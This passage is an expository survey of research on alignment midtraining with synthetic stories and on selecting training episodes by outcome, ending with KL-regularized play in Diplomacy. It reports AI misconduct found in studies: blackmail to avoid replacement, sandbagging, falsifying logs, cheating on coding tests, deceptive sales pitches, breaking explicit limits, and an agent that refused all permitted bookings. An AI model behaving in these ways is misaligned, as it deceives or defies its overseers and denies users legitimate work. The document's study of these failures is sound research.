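In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled study of the idea. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a later stage of next-word training called *midtraining*. The models differed in the text about AI in their training data.

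One model was trained on the ordinary text. For the second model, a program removed documents that contained terms such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating remaining documents. The third and fourth models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly or well, respectively.

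The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. The bad action always offered the AI something useful, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote 2,671 questions from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI risk, and 1,503 from a textbook on AI safety. Tice and colleagues put each question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders, because small models often favour whichever option comes first.

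For each article question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose well, and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents included stories, research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters. The documents in which it chose well often showed the AI considering the bad action and explained why it chose the better one. The researchers generated no documents for the textbook questions, to test whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

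The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In all columns the prompt told the model that it was an AI. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Text about AI | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
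| Bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Bad examples at the end only | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Good examples at the end only | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 13.5% |

Filtering reduced bad choices by about 14 percentage points on the article questions, which is fair evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes such choices more likely. But the filter was crude. Some of its most common triggers were technical terms such as "neural networks", and it caught a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than filtering and didn't require anyone to find and delete the bad ones.

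The 9.2% on the article questions is weak evidence of how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations, since it had read thousands of documents about each situation tested. The fall from 39.6% to 5.9% on the textbook questions is better evidence, but those questions were still fairly similar to the article ones. The same model wrote both sets in the same format, and both concern the risks that AI safety researchers discuss most. A model could do well by learning that an AI picks whichever option sounds open and deferential. That habit would be useful, but it is harder to apply when nobody has written out the honest option next to the dishonest one.

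Before the assistant training, the timing of the synthetic documents made a large difference. The two "end only" models were trained on them only in the final billion tokens, half of which were synthetic, but changed more than the models trained on roughly ten times as many over the whole of training. Bad examples spread throughout training had almost no effect on the textbook questions, whereas adding them only at the end raised bad choices to 67.9%.

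### Whether the effect survives assistant training

For the assistant stage, Tice and colleagues trained every model on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of answers, using direct preference optimization. The models with good examples kept most of their advantage. The model with bad examples throughout pretraining became better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to correct, as Li and colleagues had found with toxic text. But bad examples at the end of pretraining still left the assistant worse than the ordinary one.

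This was a mild test of whether the effect of the good examples lasts, because the assistant training was about something else. It reduced the ordinary model's bad choices on these questions only from 44.7% to 41.0%, probably because its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, models of about the same size from the Allen Institute for AI, chose the bad action on 13.0% and 13.6% of the article questions with the same prompt, about as rarely as the models with good examples. Their training differed in many ways, so we can't tell which part was responsible. Their scores still suggest that a developer can get similar results by other means, and that the gain over a well-trained assistant may be much smaller than the gain over this baseline.

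The researchers also continued training the assistants on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of bad choices stayed roughly the same. But fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four of the main models, including the one trained on good examples, behave badly in unrelated situations too. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow set of bad examples has this effect.

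### The cost in ability and in knowledge of AI

On seven ability tests, the finished assistants averaged 49% when trained on ordinary text, 48% with filtered text, 45% with good examples throughout training and 47% with good examples at the end. Tice and colleagues consider these drops minor, but some individual scores fell further. With good examples throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning, where guessing gives 50%. Part of this may be chance, because the researchers trained each model only once. When they added good examples to filtered text instead, the model scored 84% and 66% on those two tests but only 24% in mathematics, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text.

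Filtering has a drawback that these tests don't measure. The researchers think a model that has read almost nothing about AI in high-stakes situations probably doesn't know the considerations that bear on deceptive and harmful actions. They inferred this from the training data and did not test it directly. If they are right, such a model would be a poor choice for checking another AI's work, because it would not know what kind of deception to look for.

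A personality test gives some indirect support. The models answered questions in the role of an AI, such as whether it would be acceptable to destroy someone's business in revenge. Before assistant training, the filtered model gave more manipulative, narcissistic and callous answers than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a poor grasp of how an AI should behave, which pushed its answers towards chance. The model had presumably read plenty about revenge between people, but it lacked text connecting human norms about revenge to its own role. This looks like a form of norm loss, although assistant training removed most of the differences in personality scores.

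Good examples reduced manipulative and callous answers but hardly changed broader traits such as agreeableness. The documents were about AI deceiving overseers and seeking power, so their effect on general character may be limited to behaviour related to those subjects. None of these tests covers whether an agent keeps a promise or returns what it borrowed.

### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

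Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, particularly for models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether the effect would survive it.

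The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents from the earlier study, about 340 million tokens, and another copy on the same number of bad ones. A third copy skipped this step. All three then received the same reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering, with rewards for answers that a program could verify. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents. The three models ended up with about the same general ability.

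On the original two-option questions, the models ranked as predicted, with the model trained with good documents doing best and the one trained with bad documents doing worst. The differences were smaller than in the earlier study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three models chose well much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, which left less room for improvement.

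The seven chat tests were less similar to the training documents. They included tests of compliance with OpenAI's written rules for its models, deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT conversations, and a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. On five tests, the models trained on good and bad documents did about equally well. The model trained on good documents did better on the blackmail test, while the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs. Both did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained on neither.

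In the last group of tests, the models acted as agents. Some tasks offered chances to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose. Others set coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating. The model with good documents did best at not colluding with another agent or falsifying logs, and worst on a task about verifying long documents. Averaged over all the agent tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

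### Why good and bad stories might have similar effects

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made AI misconduct more *salient*, or prominent, to the model. A model learns what hiding a security flaw looks like from a document about an AI deciding whether to hide one, whichever choice the AI makes. Later reinforcement learning might then instil good habits more efficiently. This fits the result from the smaller models, where bad examples early in training led to a better assistant. If models simply copied the AIs they read about, those examples could only have made the assistant's conduct worse.

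The experiment can't confirm this, because the comparison model had no extra training, and training on any additional 340 million tokens might have had some effect. A fairer comparison would include one model trained on the same amount of unrelated text and another trained on neutral discussions of AI safety in which no AI makes a choice.

The type of document is another possible reason. OpenAI used only invented scenarios in which an AI chooses between two courses of action, and mentions demonstrations of good conduct and explanations of a model's rules as alternatives. Tice and colleagues had already found that documents about specific high-stakes choices worked much better than two kinds of stories. One kind was public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and the other was stories about a virtuous character with an invented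 name. Long stories spend many words on scenery and plot, and a small model may not be able to connect a companion's loyalty in a novel with a decision about disabling a monitor. The more direct documents also resembled the test questions more closely, which would have raised the scores of models trained on them anyway.

Documents might also work better at another point in training, or in larger amounts. OpenAI added them between pretraining and reasoning training, and suggests that the effects of earlier exposure might last longer. Results from the smaller models support this only slightly. After assistant training, models that had seen good examples throughout chose badly 12.4% of the time on the article questions, compared with 14.4% for models that had seen them at the end, a difference that matters little in practice.

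The most worrying possibility is that the documents make a model better at recognising tests. Many describe AIs being observed by safety researchers. A model trained on thousands of them may behave well because the situation resembles an experiment, and it would learn this equally from stories of good and bad AI behaviour. OpenAI raised the problem but did not control for it. Until someone does, a low rate of misconduct in artificial scenarios is uncertain evidence of how a model will behave in real work.

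### A more encouraging result from Anthropic

Two months later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reported better results at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They investigated why the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests when faced with replacement. They attribute this to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When a model worked with tools in an unfamiliar setting, they think it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

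To change those expectations, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic stories about AIs that act in line with Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Even 14 million tokens of these stories reduced misconduct significantly, although the stories did not involve blackmail or resemble the tests. A larger set, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or dealing with criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. These results seem to conflict with the weak results from fiction in the earlier study, but the two studies' stories and models differed too much to say why. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features make the stories work.

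They also found that the effect of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning. Models trained on the documents behaved better at the start and kept their lead as all the models improved. But this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, so the reinforcement learning pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, which neither directly reinforced nor discouraged what the models had learned about good AI. The two results are compatible if good expectations fade during later training unless that training supports them.

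A harder case is later training that rewards bad conduct, such as cheating to make code pass its tests. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in such an environment. The lowest blackmail rate they achieved with documents and stories alone was also nearly one in five. Anthropic got lower rates by adding training on carefully reasoned answers, which belongs with the methods for fine-tuning an ethical character.

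### When later training favours something else

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the harder case with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that sets out which crews qualify and whose turn it is. Another described clerks who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

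Each version of the largest model trained on 190 million tokens of one kind or the other, and then on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew. In tests where they pointed to different crews, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The example decisions were consistent with both rules, so the difference came from the documents.

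This no longer held when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. In conversation, the first model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A model's statements about its values are evidently a poor guide to whether the effect of training on good examples has lasted.

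Although 2% sounds tiny, it was all the evidence that could separate the two motives. Bayes' rule gives

odds after = odds before × the product of p(example | charter) / p(example | profit) over all examples

An example that fits both motives equally well has a ratio of 1, so adding more of them doesn't change the odds. Suppose each of the 164 conflicting examples is only 1.1 times as probable under profit as under the charter (an invented figure). Together they multiply the odds in favour of profit by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million, which would overwhelm odds of 9 to 1 for the charter. Real models don't follow this calculation exactly, as the remaining 13% and 46% show, but it explains why a large volume of good stories can have less effect than a few clear examples of what the model should do.

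The type of later training also mattered. In another model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34% when the researchers trained on ambiguous examples by imitation, but by only 8% when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that wrote out its reasoning often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheaper crew anyway. It was unclear whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was disregarding them.

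Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach norms that later examples leave out. They trained models on correct charter decisions that illustrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Training the models first on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. Describing a good AI will therefore probably instil some commonsense norms but not others.

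These experiments are limited because most conditions had a single training run and the charter was an invented set of shipping rules. An enormous amount of human writing supports norms such as not stealing, so they may be harder to remove than the charter's rules. But plenty of human writing also supports profit-seeking, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have leaned somewhat towards it before the experiments.

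Researchers have also used such documents to try to limit the effects of bad conduct in later training data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary to stand for a quarantine. Their documents described AIs that misbehave inside the quarantine, for research purposes, and behave well outside it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice, with the token in every prompt, and tested it without the token.

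In a model with 120 billion parameters, dangerous advice fell to 21%, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but not trained on the documents. Misconduct on other tests fell from 41% to 17%. Some of the bad advice in the training examples was in German or Shakespearean English, and the model still carried these harmless styles over to other tasks, so it kept part of what it learned from the examples while dropping much of the vice. The method also reduced misconduct learned through reinforcement learning.

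The results did not replicate reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Prompts worded like those in the quarantine also brought back some of the misconduct, even without the token. A much simpler method reduced dangerous advice further and preserved the harmless styles better. It adds an instruction during fine-tuning that describes the model as an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice, and leaves the instruction out afterwards.

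## Imitating the episodes that turned out well

A developer with records of people or programs at work can also keep only the *episodes* (complete attempts at a task) that turned out well and train an agent to imitate them. This requires a score for how each attempt ended, but no list of vices or classifier of conduct. The agent therefore learns whatever conduct went with success.

### How the decision transformer works

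Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict actions the way a language model predicts words. They wrote each recorded episode as a sequence:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is the state, meaning what the agent observes at that step, and a is the action it took. R̂ is the return still to come, which is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. The software can fill in R̂ because the episode is already over. For actions chosen from a list, training then minimises

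L = −Σ log π(aₜ | R̂₁, s₁, a₁, …, R̂ₜ, sₜ)

where π is the model's probability for the action that the record contains. This is ordinary imitation with the return as an extra input. The model trains on bad episodes as well as good ones.

Nobody knows how the episode will end while the agent is acting, so the developer enters the return they want. The model predicts the action that went with such a return in similar situations. As each reward arrives, the software subtracts it from the requested return. If the developer asks for 10 points and the first move earns 3, the next request is for 7. The requested return works like the "good" marker in conditional training, except that it is a number and changes during the episode.

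This method can learn a lot even from poor data. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross a second room and open a door in a third, with a reward only at the end. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions. An agent trained to imitate all of them succeeded 1.4% of the time, while the decision transformer succeeded 71.8%.

### Asking for a high return or copying the best episodes

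A simpler method is to rank the episodes by return and imitate only the top share. On the key-and-door task, an agent that imitated only the successful episodes succeeded 69.9% of the time, almost as often as the decision transformer. Chen and colleagues made the same comparison on simulated robots and Atari video games. In the table, a score of 100 matches an expert program on the robot tasks and a professional player on the games.

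| Task | Decision transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (average) | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| *Breakout* | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| *Pong* | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| *Qbert* | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| *Seaquest* | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

When robot data was plentiful, imitating the top 10% of episodes worked as well as the decision transformer. The Atari experiments used only 1% of the available recordings, so discarding most episodes left too little to learn from, while the decision transformer could still use the weaker ones. But its advantage in the games was uneven. It scored slightly lower than plain imitation on *Qbert*, and its *Breakout* score varied widely over three training runs.

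### When a good result was luck

Both methods treat the actions in a successful episode as examples of how to succeed, but the success may have been luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a one-move game with three possible actions. The recorded player chose among them at random with equal probability.

| Action | Average payoff | Chance of a return of 1 | Share of the episodes that returned 1 |
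|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choice | 1 | 100% | 2/3 |
| First gamble | −2.5 | 50% | 1/3 |
| Second gamble | negative | 0% | 0 |

The first gamble pays 1 half the time, so to average −2.5 it must lose 6, on average, the other half. An agent asked for a return of 1 imitates the episodes that returned 1, and a third of those were lucky gambles. On average it therefore gets

−2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17

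although it could have had 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the lucky gambles remain a third of the winning episodes however many there are.

The mistake comes from the selection formula, which depends on how often an action reached the target but not on what happened when it missed. The gamble would keep its one-third share even if the loss it brings half the time were 6 million instead of 6.

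Paster and colleagues prove a general version of this. An imitator with unlimited data and a memory of the episode reliably reaches a goal if and only if knowing that the recorded player reached it gives no extra information about how the environment responded along the way. (An earlier draft omitted the memory requirement, and other researchers found a counterexample.) The gambling game breaks this condition. The gamble normally pays off half the time, but the imitator learns from the episodes that returned 1, where it always paid off.

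### Grouping episodes by what the agent controlled

Their remedy, called ESPER, replaces each episode's own return with the average return of similar episodes. In the first of its three stages, one network sorts episodes into groups while a second learns to predict the environment's next response from the episode so far and the group label. Training penalises the first network whenever its labels help the second, so the labels cannot carry information about luck. Putting every episode in a single group would avoid this penalty, so training also rewards labels that help predict the agent's actions.

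The second stage estimates the average return of each group. The third trains an imitator as before, but with that average in place of the return. In the gambling game, each group can contain the episodes with one action, so winning and losing gambles are in the same group, which has an average of −2.5. The safe choice's group is the only one with an average of 1.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the decision transformer and with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of imitating successful episodes. They tested the methods on the gambling game and two harder games. In Connect Four, the agent scored 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In a shortened version of *2048*, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, it scored 1 for building a tile worth 128.

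| Game | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | at most 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| *2048* | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The decision transformer's Connect Four figure comes from the article's text. The article's results table gives 0.8, which is probably an error, since a simpler return-conditioned network scored only 0.24. On *2048*, the return-conditioned agent did no better using all 5 million recorded steps than using 5% of them.

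The Connect Four setup resembles cutting corners. The opponent plays perfectly, except that 20% of the time it fails to block the rightmost column when it should. Half the recorded episodes come from a nearly perfect player. The other half come from a player that drops every piece in the rightmost column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block. These wins look the same in the record as any others, so return-conditioned imitation copies the trick along with the sound play.

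ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and its first stage can be sensitive to training settings. The researchers designed these three tests to expose the problem, so the large gaps in the table don't show how often luck matters in ordinary data.

### When the method finds the best policy

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when asking for a high return is enough. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, they prove that the agent matches the best possible policy under these conditions:

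- Each action in a given state always has the same result, though episodes may start in different states.
- From every starting state, some share of the recorded episodes achieved the requested return.
- The request equals the best return achievable from that start, and falls by exactly the reward collected at each step.

If the environment is slightly unpredictable, the average shortfall from the requested return is at most

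ε(1/α + 2)H²

where ε is the largest chance that the environment departs from its usual response at any step, α is the smallest share of recorded episodes with the requested return from any starting state, and H is the number of steps. Suppose an episode has 10 steps with a reward of at most 1 each, the environment departs from its usual response once in 1,000 steps, and 1% of episodes achieved the requested return. The formula then allows a shortfall of 10.2, which is more than the whole return, so it guarantees nothing.

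When the requested return exceeds every return in the data, α is zero and the bound is infinite. The network still produces an action, but it has to extrapolate from episodes with lower returns. This sometimes works, and Chen and colleagues obtained higher returns in *Seaquest* by requesting a return above the best recorded one. But no theorem supports it, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the quality of the best recorded episodes fundamentally limits the method. In one of their tests, a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, so few if any recorded episodes had a positive return, and the return-conditioned agents never learned to get one.

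The method also generally fails to join the good first half of one episode to the good second half of another, because it attaches each action to the return of a whole episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this the "central limitation" of decision transformers. Methods that estimate the value of each step can join the halves, and they did better on most of the tasks that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested. (Programs that play the board game Diplomacy use value estimates too, to reweight the moves a human would probably make.)

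### A good record and good conduct

None of these experiments measured conduct, and the recordings came mostly from programs, so applying the results to norms and vices is an inference. Cutting a corner is often a gamble like the one in Paster and colleagues' game. Someone who skips a safety test usually gets away with it, and the record then shows a job finished quickly.

Suppose a company trains an agent on electricians' work records, keeping only jobs finished on time with no complaint. Electricians who test their wiring meet both conditions in 60% of jobs, and those who skip the test meet them in 95%.

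| Conduct | Share of all jobs | Chance of a good record | Kept, out of 100 jobs | Share of the kept jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the wiring | 80% | 60% | 48 | about 72% |
| Skips the test | 20% | 95% | 19 | about 28% |

Selection has made skipping the test more common. It has also discarded 33 of every 100 jobs, including 32 that the electrician did properly but finished late. If the agent then produces its own records and the company selects from them in the same way, the agent skips the test on about half the jobs after three rounds.

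A common vice can survive selection even if it succeeds less often than good conduct. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an abstract example of this. If 10% of people work carefully and succeed 90% of the time, and the rest work carelessly and succeed 10% of the time, then of every 100 attempts overall, each group contributes 9 successes. An agent that imitates the successes is careless half the time and succeeds in 50% of its attempts, when it could have succeeded in 90% by always working carefully.

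ESPER would fix part of the problem by grouping the careful electricians who finished late with those who finished on time, so bad luck would no longer count against them. It would also count the cases in which someone caught the skipped test. But if a timely job earns 1 point and a late one earns nothing, skipping the test still has the higher average return unless the penalty for getting caught is more than 7 points, because electricians who skip it are caught only once in 20 jobs. And if a fire breaks out years later and never enters the records, averaging returns can't account for it.

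The failure to join episodes matters here too. A set of records may include some salespeople who are honest but clumsy and others who are skilful but dishonest. If no episode shows both honesty and skill, asking the model for a high return leads it to imitate the dishonest salespeople. Asking for more than anyone has sold would presumably make this worse, since the model would extrapolate from whatever set the top sellers apart.

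### Language-model agents trained on their successes

*A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (2025) calls fine-tuning on high-quality episodes the conventional way to improve agents built on language models. "High-quality" often means successful. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), for example, an agent that uses software tools attempted 157 scenarios ten times each. A judge scored whether each attempt reached the goal, and the researchers kept 1,078 of the 1,570 episodes for training.

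*RC-GRPO* (2026), a close descendant of the decision transformer, also trains tool-using agents. It puts a high-reward or low-reward marker before each of the agent's turns, depending on how the episode ended. The model learns to produce good actions after the high-reward marker and plausible failures after the low-reward one. Because the marker reflects only the outcome, an agent that succeeded by breaking a rule gets the same marker as one that succeeded while following it.

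Successful episodes contain rule-breaking, but how much depends on which rules one counts. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 episodes in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on simulated customer-service tasks, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). One very common violation, writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, breaks the protocol but is hardly a vice, so the figure makes the agent's behaviour look worse than it was.

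*ScopeBench* (2026) concerns more serious violations, in which agents pursuing a goal broke explicit limits on their actions. An automatic check of the results missed 331 of the 558 episodes with a violation, and a separate judge identified those 331. In 46 of them, the agent had obtained the answer by a forbidden action but left the answer out of the work it submitted. In most of the others, the agent had broken a limit but failed to get the answer.

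Much of the research on training with successful episodes measures only whether agents become more capable, but El and Zou measured vices before and after the training. For each product, a model wrote two sales pitches, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. They did the same with election messages and social media posts. Across five measures of bad conduct in two models, conduct got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was disinformation in one model's social media posts, which fell from 7.78% to 6.64%.

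The changes were often small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches in one model and from 2.28% to 2.41% in the other. The first model's sales barely improved, so it is unclear whether its extra deception won any customers. The article's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Imitating the preferred pitches produced the sales gain and increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The 14.0% increase came from a variant that also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. Selection by outcome did make the models less honest, but by less than the summary suggests.

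Reinforcement learning can have a much larger effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training for user satisfaction, models made unsupported positive claims in 84.5% of cases where they did not know the truth, up from 20.9%.

### Scoring the act as well as the result

Some developers now check how an agent succeeded before they train on the episode. *ClawTrack* (2026) keeps an episode only if the result is right and a grader gives the steps an average score of at least 0.65. This removes lucky successes but also discards sound work that failed. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) excludes episodes in which the agent used leaked answers or got around the task's restrictions, and keeps some failures that show good diagnosis or recovery from errors. In the electrician example, this second approach would exclude the jobs with skipped tests and keep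 some careful jobs that ran late.

Selecting training episodes by judging the agent's steps need not make the trained agent less capable. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trained agents to train other models. Selecting episodes by the agent's behaviour gave an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for selecting by outcome, although selecting by outcome improved slightly more of the 12 settings (eight compared with seven). The behaviours judged were technical faults, such as training on too little data, so the result is not evidence about norms.

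A developer could also keep the scores for task and conduct separate. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes conditioning on several returns at once, so the developer could ask for high returns on both. The data would still have to contain episodes that achieved both.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) compared selecting episodes by their results with selecting them by the agent's actions. The agent, a small open model (Qwen3-8B), handled banking, travel and office tasks while attackers hid instructions in the material it read. A program checked each action against a written policy. For instance, it would refuse a payment to someone whom the user had not named and who was not in the account's records. Of 570 successful training episodes, 71 contained an action that the program would refuse. In 26 of those 71, the program was wrong because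 the user had asked for the action.

The table gives results on new tasks. For the last two rows, training continues from the model in the third row with direct preference optimization, which also uses episodes as examples of what to avoid.

| Training | Episodes that broke a rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Imitate successes | 30.8% | 35.4% |
| Imitate successes that broke no rule | 28.8% | 40.2% |
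| Then avoid episodes that broke a rule | 10.3% | 39.9% |
| Then avoid failures that broke no rule | 31.9% | 41.0% |

Imitating successful episodes reduced rule-breaking here but increased deception in El and Zou's experiments. This is probably because following an attacker's instructions often distracts an agent from its task, while exaggeration can help sell a product. Selecting episodes by outcome discourages vices that hinder success and encourages those that contribute to it.

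Removing the rule-breaking successes made hardly any further difference, since seven in eight successes already broke no rules. Most of the information about what not to do was in the failures, which an imitator of successes never uses. Results improved greatly only when Yu used rule-breaking episodes as negative examples, cutting each one off just after the forbidden action. Training the agent to avoid other failures did not help, so the improvement depended on scoring the forbidden action itself.

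The evidence comes from one author's tests of two small models, and the same checking program supplied the training signal and measured the result. Its errors also kept some legitimate actions out of the good examples.

Yu did measure what the agent lost. In 41 situations, each with a permitted and a forbidden version, the trained agent never took the forbidden action, which the original agent had taken 56.1% of the time. It took the permitted action slightly more often than before. But it had learned to tell the two apart only for payments and emails, and it refused every hotel booking and calendar entry, permitted or not. Its success rate on new travel tasks that required it to change something fell from 64.3% to zero, because those tasks all needed a calendar entry.

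## Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

An agent that only copies successful episodes is largely limited to what the people or programs in them did. Another approach is to let the agent plan its own moves but penalize it for straying from a model of ordinary human play. Researchers at Meta developed this approach for *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players constantly make non-binding agreements.

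In Diplomacy, seven players each play a European power and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins. If the game ends without a winner, a common scoring rule gives each player a share proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold. The average score is therefore one seventh, or about 14%.

On each turn, players negotiate in private, write orders for their armies and fleets, and reveal them simultaneously. Equally strong units block each other, but a unit can add its strength to another unit, including another player's, so two players who help each other can advance where neither could alone. Either can also use the turn to attack the other, which players call a stab. In the *no-press* variant, players send no messages and can signal only through moves, such as supporting a neighbour's army.

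The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, so betraying an ally (a "stab") isn't wrong in the way that breaking a contract is. It is still a useful stand-in for a vice, because it often helps the player who does it and the victims resent it.

### Why practice against itself is not enough

Programs have become superhuman at chess and Go by playing against copies of themselves. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, certain forms of this training lead in theory to a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. The guarantee disappears when players need to cooperate. Many conventions for cooperating can work, and copies of one program can settle on one that people don't use. This is clearest with language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which programs trained this way did well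 at their tasks in a language that people couldn't interpret.

The same thing happens when players cannot talk. DORA, a program trained purely by self-play, was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in the full game with people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even two equally well-trained self-play agents can each look very weak among copies of the other. An expert who reviewed DORA's games thought it took no account of vindictiveness. In one game it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia would not attack, but Russia did.

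### Paying for each step away from human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL to get both strength and human conventions. It starts from an imitation policy, π_human, trained on records of human games. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_human)

where Q(a) is the expected value of action a, and the KL divergence is

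KL(π ‖ π_human) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π_human(a))

The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, so Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/π_human(a)) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ π_human(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

This is the preference-training formula from the wallet example, with the imitation policy in place of the base model and the value of a move in place of the raters' reward.

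In Diplomacy, all seven players move at the same time, so the value of each player's move depends on what the other six do. The program therefore works in rounds. In each round, it applies the formula to every player, averages the results with those from earlier rounds, and recalculates the value of each move against those averages.

Suppose that in one position people keep an agreement 80% of the time and betray their partner 20% of the time, and that betrayal is worth 1 more than keeping the agreement. In a second position, people make a sound move 80% of the time and a careless move, worth 1 less, 20% of the time. The table shows how often the agent would betray its partner and how often it would make the careless move.

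| λ | Betrayal that gains 1 | Careless move that costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (pure imitation) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | about 40% | about 8% |
| 0.2 | about 97% | about 0.2% |

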